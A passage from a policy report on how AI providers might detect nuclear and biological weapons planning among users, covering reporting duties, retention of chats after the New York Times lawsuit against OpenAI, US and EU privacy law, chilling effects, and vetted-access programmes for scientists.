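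The reporting channels that AI companies have published lead to national authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported people to the police, and the NNSA helped Anthropic with its classifier. The NNSA would be a natural recipient for nuclear cases. It employs weapons specialists, and *Lessons Learned from Industry Engagement in Export Controls* (Dorawa and Wallace, 2023) describes its programme for training other governments to recognise risky exports. But neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has announced a procedure for sending the agency details of a flagged user, and the government's break with Anthropic in February 2026 makes such a procedure less likely for now.

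Nothing obliges an AI company to go further. Dorawa and Wallace of Sandia National Laboratories explain that export controls bind companies and can bring fines, while international safeguards bind states. Even American companies that sell reactors have no legal duties of their own under those safeguards. An AI provider is even more removed from safeguards because it handles no nuclear material and exports no equipment.

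Suppose an AI provider in California becomes worried about an engineer in another country. The local police can do nothing, so the US government has to decide what to do. It could tell the engineer's government, which would be right if the engineer belonged to a small criminal group but disastrous if the engineer belonged to that government's own secret programme. The provider often can't tell which. The US government could instead pass the information to the IAEA, or keep it and watch. Intelligence services tend to prefer watching, because disclosure may end the flow of information.

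Libya shows the risk of that choice, because some states were following the signs there while the agency was unsure what its own fragments of information meant. A provider's home government might also pass on suspicions about its rivals more readily than about its friends. The IAEA can partly protect itself by checking tips against declarations, trade data and its own samples, but this doesn't help when a government withholds a tip.

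The arrangement fails if the user is working on a secret weapons project for the provider's own government, because a report to the national authorities would go to the government running the project. For nuclear weapons this is a limited problem today, because most of the leading hosted models come from the United States and China. The non-proliferation treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, so their weapons work does not count as proliferation. The problem would be greater for a provider in a state that was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons. It is also greater for biological weapons, because the convention that bans them makes no exception for any member. A direct route to an international body would be most valuable in these cases, but a government hiding a weapons project would also have the strongest motive to forbid it.

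### Voluntary reports and compulsory ones

Both the IAEA's outreach and the forum's agreement are voluntary. Two compulsory systems in other fields show what a legal duty could change.

| Arrangement | Who reports | What prompts a report | Who receives it | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA outreach | Suppliers, mostly through governments | A suspicious purchase enquiry or a refused export | IAEA | Voluntary |
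| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member AI companies | A model's weakness, an attack on it or a worrying capability | Other members | Voluntary |
| US suspicious activity reports | Banks and other financial firms | A suspicious transaction, for banks generally of $5,000 or more | The Treasury's financial crime unit | Compulsory, normally within 30 days |
| EU rule on explosives precursors | Sellers and online marketplaces | A suspicious purchase, or an attempt at one | A national contact point | Compulsory, within 24 hours |

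American banks must report completed or attempted transactions that they suspect involve crime or that have no apparent lawful purpose. They have 30 days to file after first noticing the facts, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a unit of the US Treasury, which received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. That is more than 12,000 a day, compared with about two police referrals a day by OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

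The law gives banks the kind of protection that Project Alpha's firms wanted. It shields a bank from lawsuits by customers over its reports, and it forbids the bank to tell customers that it has reported them. This removes much of the fear that keeps companies from reporting, but it also removes a reason for restraint. Banks face penalties for missing a suspicious transaction and hardly any for reporting an innocent one, so they report a great deal. Diab expects AI companies to do the same if they are required to report violent threats. The Treasury's unit can store millions of reports and search them later for a name, so even a poor report is occasionally useful. But storing millions of conversations about weapons would be much more intrusive than storing records of bank transfers.

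The EU's rule on explosives precursors, Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, is narrower. It has applied since February 2021 and covers chemicals that people can turn into homemade explosives. A seller must report a suspicious purchase or attempted purchase within 24 hours of judging it suspicious, and must give the customer's identity if possible. The report goes to the contact point in the member state where the purchase or attempt took place. The regulation lists the chemicals and describes some warning signs, such as a customer who can't plausibly explain the intended use or who wants an unusual quantity.

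An AI company would have no such list to work from, and it has many more merely curious customers than a chemical supplier does. Jurisdiction is also harder to establish than it is for a purchase, because a conversation may involve a user in one country, a server in another and a company in a third.

A duty modelled on the precursor rule could still work for a small class of conversations, such as requests for help obtaining nuclear equipment secretly or hiding an enrichment plant from inspectors. The duty would be defined by what the user is trying to do, so it would not cover a student's question about how enrichment works. A deadline closer to the banks' 30 days would suit these cases better than 24 hours, because specialists need time to read the whole account and a project at the study stage will rarely change much in a month. If there were an immediate threat to life, the company could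 call the police at once, as it does now.

The reports would need to go to a national unit with nuclear and biological specialists, since ordinary police could do little with them. Financial crime units offer a model for cases that cross borders. Many countries have one, and the units exchange information through a network called the Egmont Group. A nuclear equivalent could ask its counterpart abroad whether a supplier had reported the same institute, and could send fuel-cycle cases to the IAEA. It would still depend on each government's willingness to share information, a condition that has limited the IAEA's outreach since 2006.

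## The court order to keep ChatGPT conversations, and the cost to privacy

A specialist unit can judge a suspicious series of questions only if the provider still has them, so retention (how long and in what form a provider keeps conversations) limits how far back anyone can look. Weapons projects can take years, which is a reason to keep conversations for a long time. But a company that keeps them for one purpose can't stop a court from demanding them for another. In 2025 the court in a copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and it later ordered the company to hand over 20 million others.

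### Chats that users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI models on its articles, and other news organisations later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their work. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation of the logs, and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May the company still had not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

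OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already had tens of billions of conversations and the deleted ones could add little. She refused on 16 May. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such users exist, a sample of the surviving chats understates the infringement. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, left the order in place on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

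Deleting a chat is also evidence of weapons planning, since a planner has more reason to delete than a student has, but it is weak evidence by itself. As an invented example, suppose planners delete half their chats and everyone else deletes a tenth. A deleted chat is then about five times as likely as the average chat to have come from a planner. If one chat in a million comes from a planner, about one deleted chat in 200,000 does, and the other 199,999 were deleted for ordinary reasons.

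OpenAI's chief operating officer described which customers the order affected in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). It covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most customers of the API, the interface through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the Edu version for universities. It also did not affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI never logs what they send or what the model answers and so had nothing to preserve.

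Normally, deleting a chat removes it from the user's account immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days. Under the order, deleted chats still disappeared from the account, but OpenAI kept copies in separate storage. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) refers to copies of inputs and outputs, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats* (2025) mentions only outputs. The difference may matter little for early warning, because a reader can usually infer the question from the model's answer.

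The extra retention probably did not improve safety, though. According to Lightcap, only a small legal and security team could open the copies, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI's misuse investigators presumably could not read a planner's deleted questions, even if the copies included them.

On 3 June, OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order made it abandon its promise to let users decide whether it kept their conversations. A few users tried to intervene, but the court turned them away because they were not parties to the case, as Ars Technica reports. Judge Wang had told the two sides on 27 May that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law.

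On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement between the newspapers and OpenAI. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve conversations as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to web domains that the newspapers had identified, wherever the users were. An update of 22 October to Lightcap's post confirmed that OpenAI was still storing some user data from April to September 2025. The April data presumably came from chats that were awaiting erasure when the order arrived.

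### From keeping to handing over

Meanwhile, the newspapers sought chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They first asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 the company proposed to search those 20 million and produce only those involving the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November, Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on 24 November and updated its objections on 10 December.

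Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that he accepted users' privacy interests as "sincere" but thought that the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order on evidence in the case protected them sufficiently. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from the subjects of wiretaps, because the users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

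On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more anonymous conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered, so the full set of logs was still not known after more than a year of argument about them. The conversations dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

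Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) reports that in July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence. The company called the allegations false and accused The New York Times of invading the privacy of people uninvolved in the case. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI told the court on 14 August that it had not violated a preservation order. The main question, whether training on news articles is lawful, was still before Stein in September, when Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* described the latest filings.

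Removing names protects users less than it seems to, because people mention their employers, illnesses and relatives in their chats. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticizes the November order for this reason, and for exposing people who have no stake in the case. De-identification also makes the chats less useful for early warning, because an investigator who found a weapons plan among the 20 million would have no account to connect it to.

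Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports lawyers' view that OpenAI might have avoided the problem by collecting less data and keeping it for less time. Doing so would help a company worried about lawsuits, but it would also make it harder to recognise a weapons project that lasts two years.

### What three providers keep

The table lists the main rules. The rules for OpenAI and Anthropic come from their help pages and from accounts of their policies. Google's come from its 2025 privacy notices for the Gemini app and from its cloud documentation.

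| Provider | Ordinary conversations | Deleted conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations | Business customers with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them; unsaved temporary chats for up to 30 days | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions | Longer where security or the law requires | Never logged |
| Anthropic | Five years if the user allows training; a 30-day rule otherwise | Erased within 30 days | Up to two years; classifier scores up to seven | Generally not stored, but 30 days for its most capable models |
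| Google | 18 months by default, which the user can change; up to 72 hours if the user turns history off | Removed from the account, except copies that reviewers have read | Up to three years for chats that reviewers have read, separated from the account | Not stored if the customer turns off caching and gets an exemption from abuse logging |

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* also exempts chats from erasure if the company has already separated them from the user's account. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat FAQ*. The five-year figure for Anthropic comes from *Anthropic privacy update Claude users face 5 year data retention choice*. The 30-day rule appears to set how quickly Anthropic erases a chat after the user deletes it, so a chat left in the history can last much longer.

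Anthropic applies the two-year and seven-year retention periods to chats that its automated systems flag as violations, in both consumer and business products. A flag therefore affects privacy before anyone checks whether it is right. If the classifier wrongly flags a novelist's chat, Anthropic may keep it for two years.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each changed their policies to allow longer retention for safety reasons. On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, its most capable, for 30 days on every platform that offers them. This appears to rule out zero retention for those models. *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that in May OpenAI reserved the right to keep deleted business chats beyond 30 days where reasonably necessary to protect its services or others from harm.

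### Why slow projects need months of records

A 30-day retention period is short compared with a weapons project. Suppose a planner has 20 relevant conversations spread evenly over a year and deletes each one immediately. At any moment, the provider would hold fewer than two of them on average. Keeping flagged chats for longer helps only partly, because chats the classifier didn't flag still expire. If the eighth conversation is the first to be flagged, the provider has probably already erased six of the previous seven, and those might have been the routine questions about pumps and licences that would have explained it.

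Keeping everything for longer would fix this at a price that is easy to calculate. If a provider handles $\lambda$ conversations a day and keeps each for $T$ days, the number in storage settles at

$$S = \lambda T$$

If a provider handled 10 million conversations a day (an invented figure), it would have 300 million in storage if it kept each one for 30 days, and 7.3 billion if it kept each one for two years. With two-year retention, one theft or court order could reach about 24 times as many conversations. If one conversation in a million were concerning, the two-year store would contain 7,300 concerning conversations.

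Outsiders don't always need much skill to get into stored chat logs. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories.

Police can also search a large store of records without starting from a suspect, by using a reverse keyword warrant to ask a company for everyone who searched for particular words in a given period. Denver police used one to find people who had looked up the address of a house before a fatal arson attack there. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in search histories but allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. An archive of prompts would attract the same kind of request, and a prompt usually reveals more than a search term.

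Keeping only the classifier's scores, as Anthropic may for up to seven years, is a partial solution. A provider could see that the same account was flagged in March and again in November without storing either conversation. But nobody can check a score without the text, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the March flag was a mistake, and the user couldn't cite the conversation to dispute it.

### What US law lets a provider disclose

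The main American statute on stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars certain companies that serve the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with several exceptions. One lets a company voluntarily disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay.

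The words "without delay" in the emergency exception fit a threat to shoot people tomorrow much better than a first enquiry about enrichment. They may help explain why OpenAI's threshold for referrals mentions imminence. Another exception covers evidence of a crime that the company came across inadvertently, but it is unlikely to cover evidence found by a classifier built to look for it. The act also limits its definition of a government body to federal, state and local bodies in the United States, so the emergency exception does not let a covered company send a conversation directly to the IAEA. The company could give the agency account details, which the act restricts less than the contents of conversations.

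It is uncertain whether the act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for two kinds of business. One is an electronic communication service, such as email, which lets people send and receive messages. The act lets the recipient of a message disclose it, and a chatbot company both carries the user's message and runs the system that receives it.

A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, which sounds closer to what ChatGPT does. But the act protects such data only if the customer has not authorised the company to use it for anything beyond storage and processing. A provider whose terms let it train models on chats, or perhaps even search them for misuse, may fall outside that definition. If so, users whose chats the company examines more would have less protection under the act. Services sold under business contracts that forbid training fit the definition better.

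If the act does not apply, the limits on a referral come from the provider's own privacy promises, consumer-protection law and state law. If it does apply, it has no general exception for civil lawsuits, and courts have usually refused to let civil litigants subpoena the contents of people's email from their providers. The orders in the Times case required OpenAI to produce chats as evidence in a suit against itself, and do not settle how the act classifies those chats.

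### When the government demands a conversation

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Taken literally, it would also cover every prompt a user sends to a company's AI model.

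*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's mobile-phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining at least seven days of such records was a search that generally requires a warrant. It reasoned that the records were deeply revealing and reached far back in time, and that a phone produces them automatically, without the owner having a real choice.

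Months of chats can reveal at least as much as a map of someone's movements, and they also reach far into the past. But users type them deliberately. Stein made this point when he said that users submit their chats voluntarily, though he was deciding a dispute over evidence in a civil case, not applying the Fourth Amendment. A closer precedent might be *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in the contents of email even though a provider stores it. That comparison is also imperfect, because an email provider delivers messages to someone else, whereas an AI provider's own system answers them.

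A government that wants to read a suspect's chats would be prudent to get a warrant, and OpenAI's published policy is to ask American authorities for one before disclosing content. But the government can't get a warrant for someone it hasn't identified, so early warning requires the provider to search chats first. That search can become legally suspect if the provider conducts it for the government.

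### When a company's search becomes the government's

A company that searches its own systems and reports what it finds does not violate the Fourth Amendment, because the amendment binds only the government and those acting for it. Officials may then look at what the company looked at, but they generally need a warrant to search further.

*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) applied both rules. AOL's filter compared email attachments with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, and it matched one of the four attachments to Ackerman's email. AOL closed his account and sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The appeals court held that the centre was a government body, or at least acted as the government's agent, partly because federal law gives it duties and powers that private citizens don't have.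 AOL had not opened the email, so the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search and had done so without a warrant. The court later upheld Ackerman's conviction because the investigators had acted in good faith.

Courts commonly decide whether a private searcher is acting for the government by asking whether officials knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help them or had purposes of its own. Encouragement by the government can also count. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railways fell under the Fourth Amendment even where federal rules permitted the tests but did not require them. The government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests, and claimed a right to the results.

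Anthropic's nuclear classifier is closer to a government search than an ordinary spam filter is. The National Nuclear Security Administration supplied the indicators and checked the labels on test prompts, so it knew about the search and helped to design it. But no law requires Anthropic to run the classifier, the company uses it to enforce its own usage policy, and the agency did not receive users' conversations under the arrangement that Anthropic described. A court would probably treat the search as private on those facts.

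The answer could change if the agency asked for every flag, paid for the scanning, or altered the indicators to catch a person it already suspected. It could also change if Congress required providers to search. The federal law on child abuse material avoids this by requiring companies to report what they find while expressly leaving them free not to search. Any duty to report weapons-relevant requests would need the same separation, so a provider could comply without ever searching.

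*Ackerman* also affects who should read a flagged conversation. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have accepted such evidence, reasoning that a fingerprint match makes the contents virtually certain. A classifier's flag on new text gives no such certainty, especially if only one flag in a thousand is true. A prosecution is therefore safer if an employee of the provider reads the relevant messages before officials do, but then more company staff read private conversations, including those of innocent people.

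The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches matter less for foreign state weapons programmes. Courts usually respond to an unlawful search by excluding the evidence from trial, and an inspector or diplomat may never need a trial. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court also refused the amendment's protection to a foreigner whose property American agents had searched abroad. An engineer in a secret enrichment plant overseas would therefore have a much weaker claim under the amendment than a chemistry student in Ohio.

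### European limits

The General Data Protection Regulation gives more protection to foreign users in the European Union. It applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. A provider needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, may collect only what the purpose requires, and may keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The most likely basis for safety monitoring is "legitimate interests", under which the provider must weigh its own or other people's interests against the user's.

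The regulation's preamble recognises that a company can have a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities in individual cases. A provider would find it harder to justify a standing list of users who might be building weapons, because the list could well come under Article 10, which reserves the processing of data about criminal offences for official authorities or for cases that the law specifically authorises. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, which is another reason to have a human check a flag before anyone acts on it.

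EU governments can't easily order companies to keep everything. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's calls and messages, but not their contents, for six months to two years. The court later allowed general retention only for a limited time and only against a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A specific nuclear plot might qualify, but the constant possibility of one probably would not. The Digital Services Act's duty to report suspected threats to life therefore applies to whatever data a provider happens to have kept.

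### Do people stop asking?

Monitoring also harms people who decide not to ask a question and so are never flagged. The best-known evidence is Penney (2016), *Chilling Effects*, which studied monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. In June 2013, roughly halfway through that period, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government was collecting internet data. Penney took the subjects from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and surveyed 415 internet users to check that people regarded them as sensitive.

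His design, an interrupted time series, fits one line to the months before an event and another to the months after:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $t_0$ is the month of the event, $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 afterwards, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures a sudden jump or drop, and $\beta_3$ measures a change in the trend. Penney found that views had been rising, fell abruptly by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the comparison, and then kept falling. Groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern. He also repeated the analysis without the article on Hamas, which had a huge spike in views during fighting in Gaza in November 2012.

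Penney's study is well designed, but the Boston Marathon bombing happened in April 2013, two months before the disclosures, and some of the later decline could be ordinary loss of interest in terrorism. Comparing the articles with less sensitive ones can't rule this out, because the bombing would not have raised interest in those. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* gives Penney's interpretation some support. They examined 282 Google search terms in eleven countries and found the largest falls after June 2013 among terms that people rated as sensitive both in their private lives and in relation to the government.

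In the earlier example, 10 million conversations include 10,000 on nuclear subjects, of which 10 are truly concerning. If the lawful nuclear conversations fell by 20%, students, journalists and engineers would leave about 2,000 questions unasked. A company's own classifier might not have so large an effect, since the readers Penney studied were reacting to a government programme that had been secret until that month.

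There is little direct evidence on chatbot users. Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health, some of whom wrongly believed that therapists' confidentiality rules also applied to the chatbot. The study was small and did not measure self-censorship, but it suggests that some people speak freely because they misunderstand who can read what they write. The woman in Florida who used Claude as a diary seems to have been one of them.

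Such people may become more cautious once they find out. When users learned in June 2025 that OpenAI was keeping deleted chats, one angry post on X drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The software engineer Simon Willison predicted that paying API customers might switch to other providers. Neither shows how many people changed what they asked. A provider could measure this with Penney's method, by counting conversations on sensitive subjects before and after it announces a new form of monitoring.

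### Studying groups instead of people

*Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic tool that could do such counting with much less human reading. Claude reads each conversation and extracts a few features, such as a short summary of what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out private details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these to group the summaries into clusters. Claude then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters under broader headings.

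Before an analyst sees the results, Clio drops any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for details that might identify a person. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost roughly $50.

A tool like Clio could show that questions about export licences for vacuum equipment had doubled in a month, or that a classifier was flagging a lot of news discussion. Anthropic has also used Clio to find networks of spam accounts by spotting many similar conversations, none of which looked suspicious alone. For safety investigations, Anthropic has run Clio on some business traffic, excluding certain customers with zero-retention agreements, and restricted the results to authorised staff.

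One planner is much harder to detect than a spam network. Suppose 2,000 accounts ask about uranium enrichment in a typical month. Even if they all act independently, chance alone makes that number vary by about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ from month to month. One planner adds 1, and a secret programme with 30 staff who all use Claude adds 30, so both are smaller than the ordinary variation. Even if those 30 asked questions distinctive enough to form their own cluster, a minimum cluster size of, say, 100 accounts would exclude it from the results.

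The minimum size protects users by hiding small groups, but this would also hide a weapons effort, which is a small group. An analyst could lower the minimum, or trace a worrying cluster back to its accounts, but would then be reading about identifiable people again. The low cost makes monitoring more practical but also removes some protection for users, because reading 100,000 conversations used to take so much labour that few companies would have tried it.

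### The civil-liberties objection

For many civil-liberties advocates, the main objection to monitoring would remain even if no record ever leaked. Neil Richards, a law professor, argues in *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) that people need to be able to read, think and try out ideas unwatched, because surveillance pushes them towards safe and conventional opinions. People often use chatbots to try out ideas in this way. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a tracking device on a car, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that knowing the government may be watching chills free expression. She also doubted that people should lose their privacy in information just because they share it with a company.

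The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, holds that the authorities should need a reason to suspect a particular person before they search that person's communications. It opposes reverse keyword warrants because they search everybody to find a suspect. On this view, a weapons classifier is objectionable for the same reason. A low false-positive rate does not resolve the objection, which applies to all 10 million conversations that the software examined, not just the ones it flagged.

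Defenders of monitoring reply that software that scans a harmless conversation without flagging it reveals nothing to anyone. Email filters have scanned everyone's messages for decades, and few people mind. That seems right as long as users trust that the scan won't have consequences for them. The readers in Penney's study had no particular reason to think an official was looking at their page views, but many apparently stayed away.

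Companies can also promise to use what they collect only for safety, but a court can override a company's promise about user data, as a judge did in the Times case with OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats. The newspapers' lawyers were to get the chats without names and under a protective order, which is a much smaller intrusion than a police officer reading a named account. Sam Altman has proposed an "AI privilege" that would treat talking to a chatbot more like talking to a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege could keep chats out of copyright suits and still allow some warnings, since California's therapists owe their patients confidentiality but also have a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens.

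The remaining disagreement is whether any danger justifies searching people whom nobody suspects. Requiring individual suspicion would rule out early warning, because its purpose is to find people who are not yet suspects. The case for such searches is stronger in biology, which has no inspectorate, than in the nuclear field.

Scanning is also easier to defend than storing. A provider could let ordinary chats expire on the usual schedule and preserve an account's remaining history only after a specialist had read a flagged conversation and found it worrying. US government bodies can already require a company covered by the Stored Communications Act to preserve particular records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant. This approach would lose anything the user had deleted more than a month before the flag, but it would keep 7 billion other conversations out of reach of the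 next lawsuit.

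## Restricted access for scientists, students and foreign users

People who work with reactors or pathogens ask far more of the questions that weapons classifiers are built to detect than other users do, so they probably receive most of the false flags. AI companies have begun to loosen restrictions for some researchers after vetting them. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such trusted-access programmes and still monitor how accounts behave. OpenAI's published programmes serve biologists and computer-security specialists. A nuclear engineering student, or a virologist whose university has no account with OpenAI, gets the ordinary restrictions.

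### What OpenAI asks of biologists

OpenAI describes three routes to fuller answers for biologists. Organisations can apply to use its ordinary models for biology through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, has its own application form, *Request access*.

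| Route | Who may apply | What OpenAI checks | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose mission includes the proposed research | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation | Biology work described in the application, on ordinary models |
| Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security and the intended use | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
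| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing research with clear public benefit | Government ID, business details, safety oversight and control of access | Use of OpenAI's most capable life-science model |

Dual-use knowledge can serve good or harmful purposes. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the same information underlies bioweapons, antidotes and vaccines. Vetting is meant to help by checking who is asking, since the question alone often doesn't reveal its purpose.

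Students can benefit from Trusted Access because its approved uses include supervised scientific education, but their institution has to apply; students can't apply individually.

After approving an applicant for the Special Access Program, OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons and watches for abuse. The Trusted Access terms also make customers responsible for some of the monitoring. OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse.

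That last duty could make a vetted laboratory a useful source of warnings. A laboratory manager knows what a colleague is supposed to be working on and may notice an odd request that would look routine to OpenAI. This only works if the institution is honest, because a state weapons laboratory would also have a named person in charge of oversight.

### Nuclear work

The approved uses in OpenAI's biology terms range from vaccine development to regulatory work, but none is nuclear. The company's other trusted-access programme covers cybersecurity. Some nuclear scientists have a special arrangement, under which OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to supply models to US national laboratories, partly for work on nuclear security. That agreement serves government scientists but doesn't help students or foreign reactor operators. Providers may also have private arrangements with nuclear companies.

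A nuclear access programme would be easier to run than the biology one in some respects. Governments license reactor operators, and the IAEA knows which civilian facilities hold nuclear material, so a provider could check an applicant's employer against existing records. Biology has many more laboratories and no inspectorate.

A provider would learn very little about a hedging state by checking users' employers, because the state's engineers would have real jobs in a lawful civilian programme. If the provider relaxed its monitoring of these engineers because they had passed the check, it would lose some of the evidence it might have gathered about them.

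### A student with 500 conversations

Suppose a nuclear engineering student has about ten conversations a month with an AI model about reactors, fuel or enrichment. Over a four-year degree that comes to roughly 500. Suppose also that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of such conversations (an invented rate) and that its errors are independent. The student's chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.39$$

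A history student who asks about enrichment five times has about a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged. The provider could truthfully report that 99.9% of harmless nuclear conversations pass without a flag. Engineering students face the same error rate per conversation, but they have so many more of these conversations that about four in ten would be flagged at least once before they graduate. About 9% would be flagged two or more times, which a reviewer might mistake for persistence.

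The result depends heavily on the error rate. At 3.7%, a rate that Anthropic's small test could not rule out, the engineering student would expect to be falsely flagged 18 or 19 times.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. A group of 1,000 such students would receive about 500 false flags. If the errors were independent, the flags would fall on about 390 students, mostly one each. But if the classifier repeatedly misclassified work on one thesis topic, all 500 might fall on 20 students, at 25 each. Those 20 would look very much like planners who keep coming back.

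In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a virologist in Taiwan says that OpenAI's safeguards blocked a question about whether acidity changes inside infected cells, and attributes the block to the words "virus" and "replication". Nobody outside the company can check that explanation. But if the safeguards do react to such basic vocabulary, a virologist can hardly avoid triggering them.

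A good second stage of review would protect most of these users. If it cleared 99% of false flags, the engineering student's chance of being left with one would fall from 39% to about 0.5%. But review can only prevent consequences that come after it, and some consequences are automatic.

### What happens after a flag

The mildest consequence is a delay or a missing answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra automated check can slow a response and that the product may then withhold it. It adds that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. A diabetes researcher on the forum complains of waiting for the extra check at every turn of the conversation.

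A provider can also send the question to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some biology questions to Claude Fable 5. In one of the company's 2026 cases, a researcher outside the United States used Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan work on bird flu. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that classifiers kept the researcher off the more capable models, so Claude contributed mainly data analysis and study design. Anthropic judged that Claude had given only limited help.

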